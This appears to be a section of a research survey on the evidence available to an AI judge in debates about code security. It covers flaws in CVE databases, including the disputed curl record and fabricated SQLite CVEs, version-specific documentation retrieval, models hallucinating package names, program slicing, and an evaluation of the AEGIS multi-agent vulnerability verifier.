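*VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists slow additions, conflicting information and missing vulnerabilities as the most common complaints about vulnerability databases. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source software, found that 64% of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 had no severity score from the National Vulnerability Database, according to IT Pro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn’t up to scratch anymore*.

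Dates are also unreliable. In November 2026, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had wrong publication times (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). MITRE blames an old system that it plans to retire in 2027. A wrong date rarely affects whether a version is vulnerable, but it could matter in a dispute about when a flaw became public, or in an experiment that uses dates to select test cases newer than a model's training data.

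The evidence on how well vulnerability records identify affected products is mostly testimony. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, as saying that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records have no machine-readable identifier, but he gives no number. A commenter on SQLite's user forum who tracks CVE records wrote that MITRE often enters "n/a" for the affected product because the field is compulsory. The same commenter found invented web links in MITRE's records, some of which led to unrelated sites.

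None of these figures gives the share of affected version ranges that are wrong, which a judge would most need to know when assessing a claim about a version. Some better measurements may be easy to produce. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told Starks that many of the quality measures CISA proposes could be calculated today, but that nobody publishes them.

### A disputed record: curl's CVE-2020-19909

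The program curl transfers data over networks. Its "retry delay" option sets how many seconds it waits before repeating a failed transfer. In 2019 curl converted this number to milliseconds by multiplying it by 1,000, without checking that the result would fit in the space reserved for it.

On a 64-bit system, a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds gives a product 384 larger than 2⁶⁴, so the stored value wraps around to 384 milliseconds and curl retries almost at once. Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, says 384 seconds, but one of his readers pointed out that the unit was wrong. On Windows, which used a smaller integer type here, a delay of about 25 days was enough to trigger the bug.

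Stenberg is curl's lead developer. His account and curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) give the following history:

- **27 July 2019:** Jason Lee reports the overflow to curl's security team, which decides that it is an ordinary bug.
- **29 July 2019:** The project fixes it.
- **11 September 2019:** curl 7.66.0 comes out with the fix.
- **22 August 2023:** A CVE record appears for the same bug, naming version 7.65.2. An anonymous person had requested it.
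- **25 August 2023:** The curl developers hear about the record from someone on their mailing list.

The National Vulnerability Database scored the bug 9.8 out of 10, and many other websites repeated the score. Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow was real and could cause a denial of service because curl might repeat its requests far more often than the user had asked. It marked the record "disputed" and added a note about the disagreement.

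The National Vulnerability Database doesn't remove an entry that MITRE keeps, but it offered to reconsider the score. Stenberg reports in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that its staff changed the score to 3.3 and supported their reassessment with links to Reddit discussions in which, to his knowledge, no curl developer had taken part. Ubuntu had marked its version of curl as not affected, and a commenter reported that Amazon's Linux distribution rated the same bug 4.0.

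Both sides agreed on what the code did but disagreed about whether an attacker could gain anything from it. MITRE's argument depends on an attacker who can choose the delay, perhaps through a website that passes a visitor's number to curl. Even then, the harm is a burst of repeated requests. This could justify a low score, but a score of 9.8 normally implies that a stranger could do severe damage over a network.

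In August 2023 a debater could have quoted the 9.8 severity score accurately and still misled the judge. The opponent could have used the fix, linked in the database entry, to show that the bug affected only a waiting time, but would have been wrong to claim that the overflow never existed. The judge would have had evidence that curl 7.65.2 contains an integer overflow, but not that it has a critical vulnerability.

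### Records for flaws that never existed

In July 2026 several dozen new records described serious memory flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, describes how researchers at JFrog checked six of them. They read the source code of the versions named in the records, compiled SQLite and ran the example attacks under a tool that detects memory errors. All six records turned out to be false. Three of them show how simple the decisive checks were:

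- CVE-2026-51302, with a score of 9.8, blamed a function that did not exist in the named version, 3.41.0. SQLite's developers added it in 2025.
- CVE-2026-51296, with a score of 7.5, pointed to lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines.
- CVE-2026-51303, with a score of 9.8, claimed that version 3.51.3 had fixed the flaw. The file in question was identical in that version and the one before it.

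None of the example attacks caused a memory error, and some were not valid queries. JFrog concluded that 54 of the 55 advisories from the same GitHub account were fabricated and that the other described a real bug. Because these advisories all came from one account, they can't be used to estimate the share of false records overall.

The first of these records shows that agreement on severity can mean little, because three organisations scored a flaw in a function that the named version did not contain. The National Vulnerability Database rated the flaw critical, as did CISA in its added data, and Red Hat initially gave it the maximum score of 10.0 before lowering it to 7.6.

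In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, SQLite's lead developer, Hipp (2026), wrote that MITRE never contacted the project. He also passed on a report from the Linux company SUSE, which had given many of the records to Anthropic's Claude, and Claude labeled them fabricated. This suggests that a model acting as a critic can catch such records, at least when it can compare them with the right version of the code. JFrog also ran the advisories through a detector of AI-written text, which is much weaker evidence because such detectors make mistakes and people now use AI to write up real flaws as well.

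MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to Coopersmith. A rejected record keeps its number, but the programme no longer treats it as a vulnerability. Rejection is strong evidence against a claim that rests only on the record, but weaker evidence about the code itself, because an authority can also reject a record as a duplicate or for procedural reasons. If the one real bug was in the rejected batch, it lost its record along with the fabricated ones.

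### The databases in late 2026

The number of new records has more than doubled in a year. VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts far exceed the total of about 66,000 that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast in June for the whole year, according to Salivio (2026) in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*.

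AI is probably the main cause of the growth in CVEs. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching for flaws with AI. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives the same explanation for the rise in its own fixes, from about 100 a month in late 2025 to a total of more than 5,100 in the first eleven months of 2026. No single programme accounts for most of the growth, and VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing project with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total. FIRST's researchers see the rise as a change in how people find and report flaws and do not think software has become much worse.

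The National Vulnerability Database was already behind before this surge. A backlog began in early 2024, and submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The database's staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. The same number would cover only about 42% of the records VulnCheck had counted by mid-November 2026.

On 15 April 2026 NIST therefore stopped trying to add details to every record. It now prioritizes certain groups, including flaws on CISA's exploited list and flaws in critical software. Other records still appear in the database but have no scheduled date for analysis. NIST also moved the unprocessed records from before March 2026 into this unscheduled group. People can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular record.

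These changes affect how a judge should read an entry. A missing score or product list now usually reflects NIST's workload, so a debater is wrong to present it as a sign that the flaw is minor or doubtful. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the numbering authority has supplied one, so an entry often has no second score to compare. Once NIST has processed a record, it repeats its analysis only if it knows of a later edit that materially affects the details, so the product list may be older than the description beside it. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI, as Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

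The CVE programme also depends on a single funder, the US government. Its contract with MITRE almost lapsed in April 2025, before the government extended it at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. The programme was still publishing records in November 2026, and CISA says it will continue to support it. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a planned amendment in June to the annual US defence bill that would have written CISA's role into law. If the programme stopped, existing records would remain useful, but new flaws would lack a shared number. The European database would not be a complete replacement, because it relies on the same numbers.

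CISA published a plan for better records in September 2026, covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. Brian Fox of Sonatype welcomed the plan but told Starks that he would wait for the data itself to improve.

### Why new code and undisclosed flaws have no record

A CVE record starts when somebody finds and reports a flaw in software that other people use. A function a programmer wrote this morning has no record, however many flaws it contains. Software that a company uses only internally rarely has one either, because no outside customer needs the warning.

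Flaws in public code can also remain unknown for a long time. Ullah and colleagues cite delays of up to two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and seven years in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Even after someone finds a flaw, its record may not appear until the maintainers have prepared a fix.

Many flaws are fixed without ever being recorded, because a database can include only those that somebody has recognised as security problems. A commenter on Stenberg's post, who receives security reports for the Linux kernel, believes that developers fix most security bugs without noticing that they affect security, though this is one person's impression.

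An empty search therefore directly shows only that the database lists no matching flaw. It should reduce a judge's suspicion more when a real flaw would be more likely to have a record. A flaw in a popular library that many researchers examine may have a substantial chance of being recorded. For a flaw in a function written today, that chance is practically zero, but a judge can still use the databases to check whether the libraries it uses have known flaws, and past cases can suggest mistakes to look for.

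## Documentation, specifications and package registries as evidence

A new function has no CVE record, but it probably calls older, documented code. Debaters can draw on three kinds of text about that code. Library documentation describes what a function does. Standards, such as the numbered RFC documents that define internet protocols, set out what software must do. Package registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, show which packages exist.

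### What each kind of text can settle

Documentation describes intended behaviour, which the code may not match. *DocPrism* (2025), a study of code that contradicts its own comments, gives an example from the open-source project Hoppscotch. According to its comment, one function returns the highest index in a list plus one, but the code returns the index without adding one. A debater who quotes the comment to show what the function returns is wrong. The comment is still reasonable evidence of a bug in the function, although the comment itself may be the mistake. The DocPrism tool flags the contradiction but does not determine whether the code or the comment should change.

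If a standard requires the programs that implement it to reject a malformed message, any program that accepts the message is wrong, even if all the others accept it too. A debater therefore can't defend one program by pointing out that the rest behave the same way. In *RFCAudit* (2025), a model compared the code of six network protocols with their RFCs and reported 47 bugs, of which developers have acknowledged or fixed 20. The other 27 may include false alarms as well as reports that nobody has answered.

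The date of a standard matters too. *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations* (2025) used DeepSeek to compare operating systems with the rules for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. All the systems followed the oldest rules, and the 15 inconsistencies it found mostly concerned newer ones. Linux 2.6.39, for example, did not fully follow RFC 7323. But that version came out in 2011 and the RFC in 2014, so the gap reflects the system's age rather than a programming mistake.

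A registry entry also shows when somebody uploaded a package, but not whether the package does what its name suggests.

### Finding the right page

A dispute about a library call usually starts with the function's name, and the project's list of dependencies often specifies the version. The safest method is then to look up the name in that version's documentation. A model still writing the code may not have the right name to look up. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) has the model generate a tentative call, then searches for documentation of functions that resemble it. Other systems search by meaning. They convert the question and every page into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts are similar, and return the pages closest to the question.

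Searching by meaning works badly across versions, because two editions of a page are nearly identical. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in which one component gained a "bias" parameter in version 2.1. A search for the parameter's default value in version 2.0 ranked the pages for 2.1 to 2.5 highest and the 2.0 page last, since only the later pages mention the parameter. A judge who read the top results would wrongly think that version 2.0 had the parameter.

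They then tested GPT-5.4-mini on 869 questions about software documentation. It answered 40.5% correctly with an ordinary search by meaning, and 85.5% when the search covered only the right document and version. Their full system, which also stores the differences between successive versions, answered 94.4% correctly. Four of the six question types required reasoning about versions, so the gain would probably be smaller on everyday questions.

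The stored differences help with claims such as "this option first appeared in Python 3.13". Often no page states this. The 3.13 page shows that the option exists in that version, but only the 3.12 page can show that it was missing before, so a debater needs to cite both. Without the stored differences, models usually guessed. About 88% of their wrong answers on such changes were confident, and one model answered 3.7 when the correct version was 3.13.

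If the pages for some versions are missing, a debater can establish at most a range of versions. When Stuhlmann and colleagues kept only 26% of the versions, their system named the exact version in 19.6% of cases but found the right range in 85.0%.

Some systems search the web instead of a prepared collection. The one in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds each library's official pages, extracts import lines and short code examples, and then discards outdated or incompatible material. This suits code generation, but a dispute about how code behaves often depends on a warning in the surrounding prose, which such a filter may remove.

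### How much the right page helps

The available experiments measure how well models write code with documentation, not how well they judge claims about code. They are still useful here because they show whether a model uses the documentation it is given.

*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, 2025) found that retrieved documentation improved models' performance on less common libraries by 83% to 220%, and that example code helped most. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the parts of the documentation more carefully. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024, on 1,670 tasks that each required a function unfamiliar to the model.

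| Material supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Description of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code of the function | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |
| Everything, but found by search | 51.0% |

The description probably scored so low because the model could not tell from it what to call. The ranking could be quite different for a judge. A description or the source code is likely to be more useful than an example for deciding whether a call escapes its input. Parameter lists mattered most for functions that had changed. Adding them to the examples raised the score for those functions from 61.2% to 71.4%, but made almost no difference for entirely new functions.

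The last row of the table combines two problems. Sometimes the search missed the right function. But even on 960 tasks where it found the function, the model scored 6.4 points lower than when it received only the complete material for that function.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also benefit from function descriptions. Models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to fill in missing calls to three Python libraries, in which 33% to 71% of the functions had changed, appeared or disappeared across the versions studied. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, partly because it revealed what the programmer was trying to do. Adding the version number brought no further gain. Telling a model to "answer for version 2.0" is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the documentation for that version.

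A page may also contradict what the model learned in training. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 270 changes to Python libraries and eleven older models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o mini. Each model received a short note about the change, either alone or with the full documentation. With the documentation, 93% of programs at least tried to follow the change, up from 75% with the note alone. The paper's counts imply that the share that followed it and ran without an error rose from 34% to 58%.

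More text did not always help. On functions whose parameters or results had changed, GPT-4o mini produced 94 working programs from the note alone and 87 with the full documentation, while CodeLlama-13B's total fell from 44 to 17.

Ashik and colleagues then told the models to reason first and check their programs against the documentation, a check that a critic with the same page could also make. The models still ignored the change in 195 of 2,970 programs. About 32 of these, or 1% of the total, used only the old function, so the models rarely reverted completely to memory. Memory may also explain some of the programs that left out a new requirement. In a much larger group of 781 programs, the models tried to follow the change but the code failed to run, often because of wrong arguments. Among the programs that followed the change, the instructions raised the share that ran from 66% to 74%.

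The evidence on outdated pages is less direct, because none of these experiments deliberately gave a model the wrong edition. The closest test is the ordinary search in the VersionRAG study, which often mixed editions. Four models answered between 42% and 66% of the questions incorrectly, but some of those errors had other causes.

Documentation may add little when the model can read the source code. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents with the source solved programming problems no better when given descriptions in addition to the problem report. Debaters would still need documentation to show what the developers intended.

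### QLCoder: documentation for output that a tool checks

A static analysis tool examines a program without running it. One such tool, CodeQL, lets users write queries for patterns such as "data from a web request reaches this parser". Models find these queries hard to write, because the query language is uncommon and keeps changing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QLCoder*, built a system that writes a query for a known vulnerability:

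1. The model, Claude Sonnet 4, can search a database containing the CVE details, the fix, CWE definitions, sample queries and the documentation for the installed version of CodeQL.
2. As it writes, a language server, the kind of program that powers suggestions in a code editor, completes names and points out errors.
3. CodeQL runs the finished query on the vulnerable and fixed versions of the project.
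4. The model receives a report of what the query found and missed, and revises it. It has up to ten attempts.

A query succeeds if it flags a path through the code that the fix changed when run on the vulnerable version, and flags none there when run on the fixed version. In one case, CVE-2025-27136, a storage program passed web requests to an XML parser that let attackers make the server fetch internal resources. The fix switched off one parser setting. The query had to follow the data across several files and recognise that the parser was safe with that setting off. An early attempt flagged nothing in either version, while the fifth flagged two paths in the vulnerable version and none in the fixed one.

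QLCoder succeeded on 94 of 176 Java vulnerabilities (53.4%), at an average of $2.90 and about an hour per query. On a sample of 20, it succeeded on 11 with all its tools, 4 without the documentation and reference material, 5 without the language server, and 2 with no tools. The sample is too small to rank the components, but documentation alone clearly wasn't enough. The documentation probably worked well here because it matched the installed version and because a misreading soon caused an error that the model could correct. Wang and colleagues had also tried web search, but dropped it because the model relied on it too much and filled its input with unhelpful text.

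A successful query may recognise little beyond the one fix, because the model sees that fix and the test uses the same two versions of the project. One query did lead to two previously unknown bugs in other projects, which is some evidence of wider use. In a debate, a debater could offer a query like this instead of just asserting where data flows. The opponent could rerun it and would only have to argue about whether it matches the claim.

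### Invented package names

Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts it as an error when a model recommends a real package from the wrong ecosystem, such as an npm package in a Python program. Invented names are dangerous because an attacker can register one and wait for people to install it, a tactic known as slopsquatting. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a package before its first upload.

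The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues (2025), who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test on five newer models and found rates from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best commercial models had therefore barely improved, but the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them at 4.8%. All five generated package names from memory, and an agent that can query the registry might avoid most of these errors.

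Even this lookup is easy to get wrong. Churilov first compared the names with an old list of packages. Checking the live registries and correcting other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The most common error involved import names, which in Python can differ from package names. For example, the package Pillow is imported as PIL. A debater who searches the registry for the imported name may wrongly conclude that working code depends on an invented package.

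In the final procedure, Churilov queried each registry in two ways and repeated both queries at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four responses agreed. If they conflicted or a query failed, the result was "unknown". Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer, since a package that exists today may not have existed then.

Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware, so a lookup of those names now finds a package. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so agreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that a package exists.

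Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was "pil". These names pass a check that the package exists, so the detector also uses a classifier trained on features of the name and its registry entry. Raj and Sahu's share is much higher than Churilov's 1% because they count existing lookalikes, whereas Churilov counts names that had no package when the model suggested them. A low-quality package is not necessarily malicious, so a debater would have to look at its publisher, files and any malware reports to judge whether it is trustworthy.

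### Silence and opposite readings

Official documentation often leaves things out. *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026) tries to fill the gaps using problems described in posts on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Such a post shows that somebody reported a problem, but possibly with another version, so it needs checking before a judge relies on it.

Documentation sometimes omits even widely used functions and types. PyTorch has had a public type called torch.Size since its earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that the official documentation did not include it until July 2024. A debater who searched the documentation for an earlier version could have wrongly concluded that the type did not exist. Installing the library and listing its contents would have shown that it did.

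Missing documentation of errors is easy to misuse in the same way. A page may describe a function's normal result but omit what happens when the input is malformed or memory runs out. This omission supports the claim that callers had no warning of a failure, but the judge needs the source code or a test to establish that the call cannot fail.

Standards are also sometimes incomplete or ambiguous. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes gaps, where the text has no rule for a situation, from forks, where it allows two or more incompatible readings. Their system, SpecLens, prompts a language model to work out from a standard what a device should do with each valid message in each state it can reach. It proposed 197 gaps and forks in 5G mobile network standards, and two experts accepted 185. In tests, 60 of them made two independent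 implementations behave differently. For example, when a valid command to release several sessions included an outdated session number, one implementation released a single session and the other cut the device's whole connection.

Two debaters could each defend a different one of those implementations without contradicting the standard. The judge should then abstain on whether either implementation breaks the standard, but can still decide whether the behaviour is harmful. In a gap, a debater who claims that a rule exists will be unable to quote it. A fork is harder to spot, because both debaters can quote the text accurately.

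Judges should not accept a claim of ambiguity too easily either. When Dang and colleagues gave whole standards to strong models such as Claude Opus 5.0 without the guided questions, fewer than half of the reported problems survived inspection. In a third, the models had treated freedom that the standard deliberately allows as a defect. The explanation may not be in the standard itself. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a review of the C++ standard in which several agents confirmed a "defect" that was a deliberate choice, recorded only in a changelog between drafts.

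## The project's own source code as evidence

Even when a new function has no CVE record or documentation, its project's source code can serve as evidence. A project like the Linux kernel is too large to show a judge in full, so a person or a program first has to pick out the few lines that matter to an argument about, for example, one copy operation.

### Why one function is rarely enough

The Linux kernel's driver for sharing USB devices over a network had a short function that released a lock on whatever record its caller passed in. The fix for CVE-2018-5814 added a check that the record exists. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* points out that nothing in the function suggested the record could be missing. The evidence was in the driver's error-handling code, which sometimes called the function without a record and crashed the kernel.

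The evidence can also be in code that the disputed function calls. *VULPO* (2025) describes CVE-2025-21982, in which a driver uses the result of a text-formatting helper without checking that the helper succeeded. The helper's name and parameters don't indicate that it can fail, but it calls a second helper that may return a null pointer when memory runs out. The small model Qwen3-4B consistently classified such code as safe when given only the driver's function, but identified the flaw when also given the helpers' code.

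Giving a model all the neighbouring code does not reliably help. In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, adding the callers, the called functions and the global variables lowered accuracy for both CodeBERT and UniXcoder, two small models that classify code without writing out any reasoning, on all three test sets. On PrimeVul, for example, UniXcoder's accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.2%. Accuracy on PrimeVul reached 67.8% only when the paper's system selected the most relevant context and used a language model trained to reason about it. Much stronger models probably cope better with irrelevant code, but they still have to find the relevant lines.

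### Program graphs and slicing

Tools find those lines by turning a program into a graph. Take this short C function:

```c
1  void store(char *src, int len) {
2      char buf[64];
3      log_call("store");
4      if (len > 64)
5          return;
6      memcpy(buf, src, len);
7      publish(buf);
8  }
```

A syntax tree records the structure of the text, for example that line 6 is a call with three arguments. A control-flow graph records the order in which statements can run, for example that after line 4 the program goes to either line 5 or line 6. A program dependence graph records two kinds of dependence. A data dependence links the place where a variable gets its value to a place that uses that value, so `len` on line 1 is linked to lines 4 and 6. A control dependence links a condition to the statements it controls, so line 4 is linked to line 6, which runs only if the length is 64 or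 less.

A code property graph combines all three. Fabian Yamaguchi and colleagues introduced it in 2014, and *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that they used it to find unknown vulnerabilities in the PHP interpreter, the encryption library OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. A user can search such a graph for a combination of conditions, such as a value that comes from a web visitor and reaches a database query without adequate cleaning.

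Slicing reduces a program to the statements connected with one point of interest. The user picks a statement and a variable, and the tool collects every statement it can reach from there by following dependence links. A backward slice, as *LLMxCPG* (2025) defines it, contains everything that may influence the chosen point, and a forward slice contains everything that the point may affect. The backward slice from line 6 contains lines 1, 2, 4 and 5 but leaves out the logging call. The forward slice includes line 7, which uses the buffer. For security questions, a tool often follows only untrusted data, from the "source" where it enters the program to the "sink" where it could do harm, as *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) explains.

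If lines 4 and 5 were missing, the backward slice would end at the parameter `len`, and the function alone could not show whether the copy is safe. To continue, the tool would have to find the calls to `store` and link `len` to the value each call passes for it.

Even a good slice needs careful reading. Line 4 looks like a complete length check, but `len` can be negative. A value of −1 passes the check, and `memcpy` then treats it as an enormous length. The graph can also miss links. Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) warn in *Representation Matters* that the dependence graphs from Joern, a widely used tool, do not capture every case where two pointers refer to the same memory. A program that frees memory through one pointer and uses it through another may therefore look harmless in the graph.

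Stoltman and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the graph improves its verdicts. On 107 functions from PrimeVul, the model was right in 53.5% of cases when given the source text, and in 83.2% when given a syntax tree and a dependence graph instead. Adding the source text to a graph often lowered the score. The 83.2% is probably optimistic, because it is the best result from ten formats compared on the same functions, and more than half of those functions concerned a single weakness, integer overflow.

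*Trusting the Tool* found almost no benefit from similar help. It kept the source text and added correct notes on which conditions guard each risky operation, and the accuracy of two DeepSeek configurations rose by only two percentage points. The notes, like the graphs in the other study, covered only the disputed function and added little that the models could not already read in the code. A larger benefit would therefore have to come from code elsewhere in the project.

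### AEGIS, from suspicious line to verdict

AEGIS, which Fang and colleagues published in March 2026, fetches such code before any argument begins. Its four agents all run on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model from 2025. The paper's main example comes from ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program. The disputed function assembles a command in a fixed-size buffer and passes it to another program.

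**Finding suspicious lines.** The first agent reads only the disputed function, so it treats parameters, global variables and the results of outside calls as data an attacker might control. It reports any line with at least a 10% chance of contributing to a vulnerability and gives each a confidence score. The highest-scoring lines move to the next step. In ImageMagick, it gave a score of 0.8 to line 359, which writes several pieces of text of unknown length into the command buffer.

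**Building the evidence trace.** The next agent slices backward and forward from each suspicious line. For line 359, this led back to the buffer's declaration on line 154 and forward to line 366, where the program runs the command. When a slice reaches a function in another file, the agent prompts the model for a yes-or-no decision on whether to inspect that function. If yes, the agent builds a graph of the other file and joins the two graphs, linking each argument to the matching parameter and each returned value to the place that receives it. Here it followed a call into `delegate.c`, which looks up the template for the command. The result is an evidence trace, the set of code lines that show where each value in the suspicious line comes from and goes to.

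**Arguing both sides.** A single agent, the verifier, first establishes what the code does and which protection would make it safe. It then writes the strongest case for the code being vulnerable and for it being safe, and both cases must cite line numbers from the trace. Fang and colleagues chose one agent over two because VulTrial's debaters kept conceding more without any new information. In the example, the verifier argued that the code was vulnerable because a long template combined with long filenames could overflow the buffer, and that it was safe because the formatting function accepts a size limit and stays within it. It decided on "vulnerable", with a confidence of 0.65.

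The last agent, the auditor, makes its own assessment of the code, then checks that every cited line exists and supports the claim attached to it. It may agree, disagree or defer to the verifier. To overturn a verdict, it has to name a specific error that changes the outcome. In one case, the auditor found that nothing in the trace showed the output exceeding the size limit, called the verifier's argument speculation and changed the verdict to "safe".

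This example illustrates the procedure well but only weakly shows the need for outside code, because the size limit that decided the case appears in line 359 itself. The claim that the formatting function obeys the limit could also have come from the function's documentation.

The verifier must assume that any check missing from the trace does not exist on that path. This rule stops a debater from winning with "the callers surely check this", the kind of claim that swayed VulTrial's review board. But the rule is safe only if the trace is complete. AEGIS follows a variable through at most ten links and expands at most 50 functions per case, and it may skip a relevant file because the model answered "no". The two traces that Fang and colleagues print in full contain several called functions but no callers. If a caller checks the length but is left out of the trace, the verifier must treat the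 check as missing and may wrongly report a vulnerability.

### Results on the PrimeVul pairs

AEGIS got 122 of the 435 test pairs right (28.0%), compared with 96 for the tuned version of VulTrial. Its accuracy on single functions was 56.8%. The table also includes two versions of AEGIS, each without one part of the reasoning, and two trained systems, ReVD and LLMxCPG. ReVD reads only the function. LLMxCPG trains one model to write searches over a code property graph and another to judge the code those searches find.

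| System | Model | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Net | Vulnerable functions found | Fixed functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 122 | 63 | 59 | 50.3% | 36.8% |
| AEGIS without the two-sided argument | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57 | 31 | 26 | 19.3% | 13.3% |
| AEGIS without the audit | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94 | 59 | 35 | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| VulTrial, tuned | GPT-4o | 96 | 51 | 45 | 57.5% | 47.1% |
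| VulTrial | GPT-4o | 81 | 50 | 31 | 59.8% | 52.6% |
| ReVD | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 78 | 10 | 68 | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| *LLMxCPG* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 28 | 18 | 10 | 34.3% | 32.0% |

AEGIS reversed only 63 pairs, so it clearly does better than guessing. It got 26 more pairs right than the tuned VulTrial but also reversed 12 more, and the net lead of 14 pairs is small enough to be due to chance. The false positive rate fell from 47.1% to 36.8%, but AEGIS also found fewer of the real vulnerabilities.

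ReVD has a higher net pair score than AEGIS, so it seems to tell the two versions in a pair apart at least as well as AEGIS does. Fang and colleagues argue that flagging most functions inflates ReVD's score, but pairs in which it flags both versions cancel out. Its drawbacks are that it needs special training and raises many false alarms.

AEGIS got 122 pairs right when it examined two suspicious lines per function, 112 with three and 93 with ten. Fang and colleagues conclude that weaker suspicions add noise and make the reasoning worse. A simpler explanation, based on their other figures, is that AEGIS flags both versions more often when it examines more lines, probably because each extra line gives it another chance to find fault. Between one line and ten, the share of vulnerable functions it flags rises from 37.5% to 74.9%, and the share of fixed functions it flags rises from 25.1% to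 62.8%. The net pair score stays between about 53 and 60 pairs with one, two, three, four or ten lines, so AEGIS distinguishes the two versions about equally well. Examining more lines also costs more, from about 5 cents per function with one line to 36 cents with ten.

### Whether the evidence explains the gain

Fang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the evidence matters more than how the agents reason about it. Testing this would require running the same agents on the same pairs without the trace, and the paper reports no such test. Every version of AEGIS in the table had the trace when it made its judgments.

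The tests that the paper does report show that the reasoning has a large effect. When the verifier gave a verdict without arguing both sides, AEGIS got only 57 pairs right, fewer than the 81 that the untuned VulTrial got with no outside code. The auditor rejected most of this version's "vulnerable" verdicts because the verifier had not supported them well enough. *LLMxCPG* also draws its evidence from a code property graph, and it got just 28 pairs right when Fang and colleagues ran it. These figures show that good evidence is not enough, though it may still be necessary.

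Fang and colleagues report one direct measurement of the trace: the share of the lines changed by the fixing commits that the evidence covered. The single most suspicious line covered 16.3% of them, and its full trace covered 71.3%. But a longer extract will usually cover more lines, and the paper gives no figure for how much irrelevant code the trace included. PrimeVul's fixes also mostly change the disputed function itself, so the measurement mainly shows that the trace includes more of that function, which the judge could have read anyway.

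The comparison with VulTrial is also limited because the two systems ran on different models. Fang and colleagues tested AEGIS only on DeepSeek-V3.1 and took VulTrial's GPT-4o results from its paper. VulInstruct, which retrieves rules from past vulnerabilities, ran on a closer model, the older DeepSeek-V3, and got 50 pairs right, but it also reasons differently. Scores vary widely even between similar models. Li and colleagues report in *Graph Is the Verifier* that Claude Opus 4.7, seeing only the function, got 27.3% of pairs right on a smaller PrimeVul test set. Cichoń and Dmitruk measured 9% for the newer Opus 4.8 on another 200 pairs. When scores vary this much, a six-point lead between systems on different models is weak evidence of what caused it.

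Fang and colleagues also used the test pairs to choose the setting of two lines per function. They tried every number from one to ten on all 435 pairs and reported the best result as the main one. PrimeVul has separate validation pairs for such choices, and *Reva* (2026), which presents another detector, made all its design decisions without the test set. The effect is probably modest, since three lines would still have given 112 correct pairs. With ten lines, however, AEGIS would have fallen just below the tuned VulTrial.

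### What the audit caught and what it got wrong

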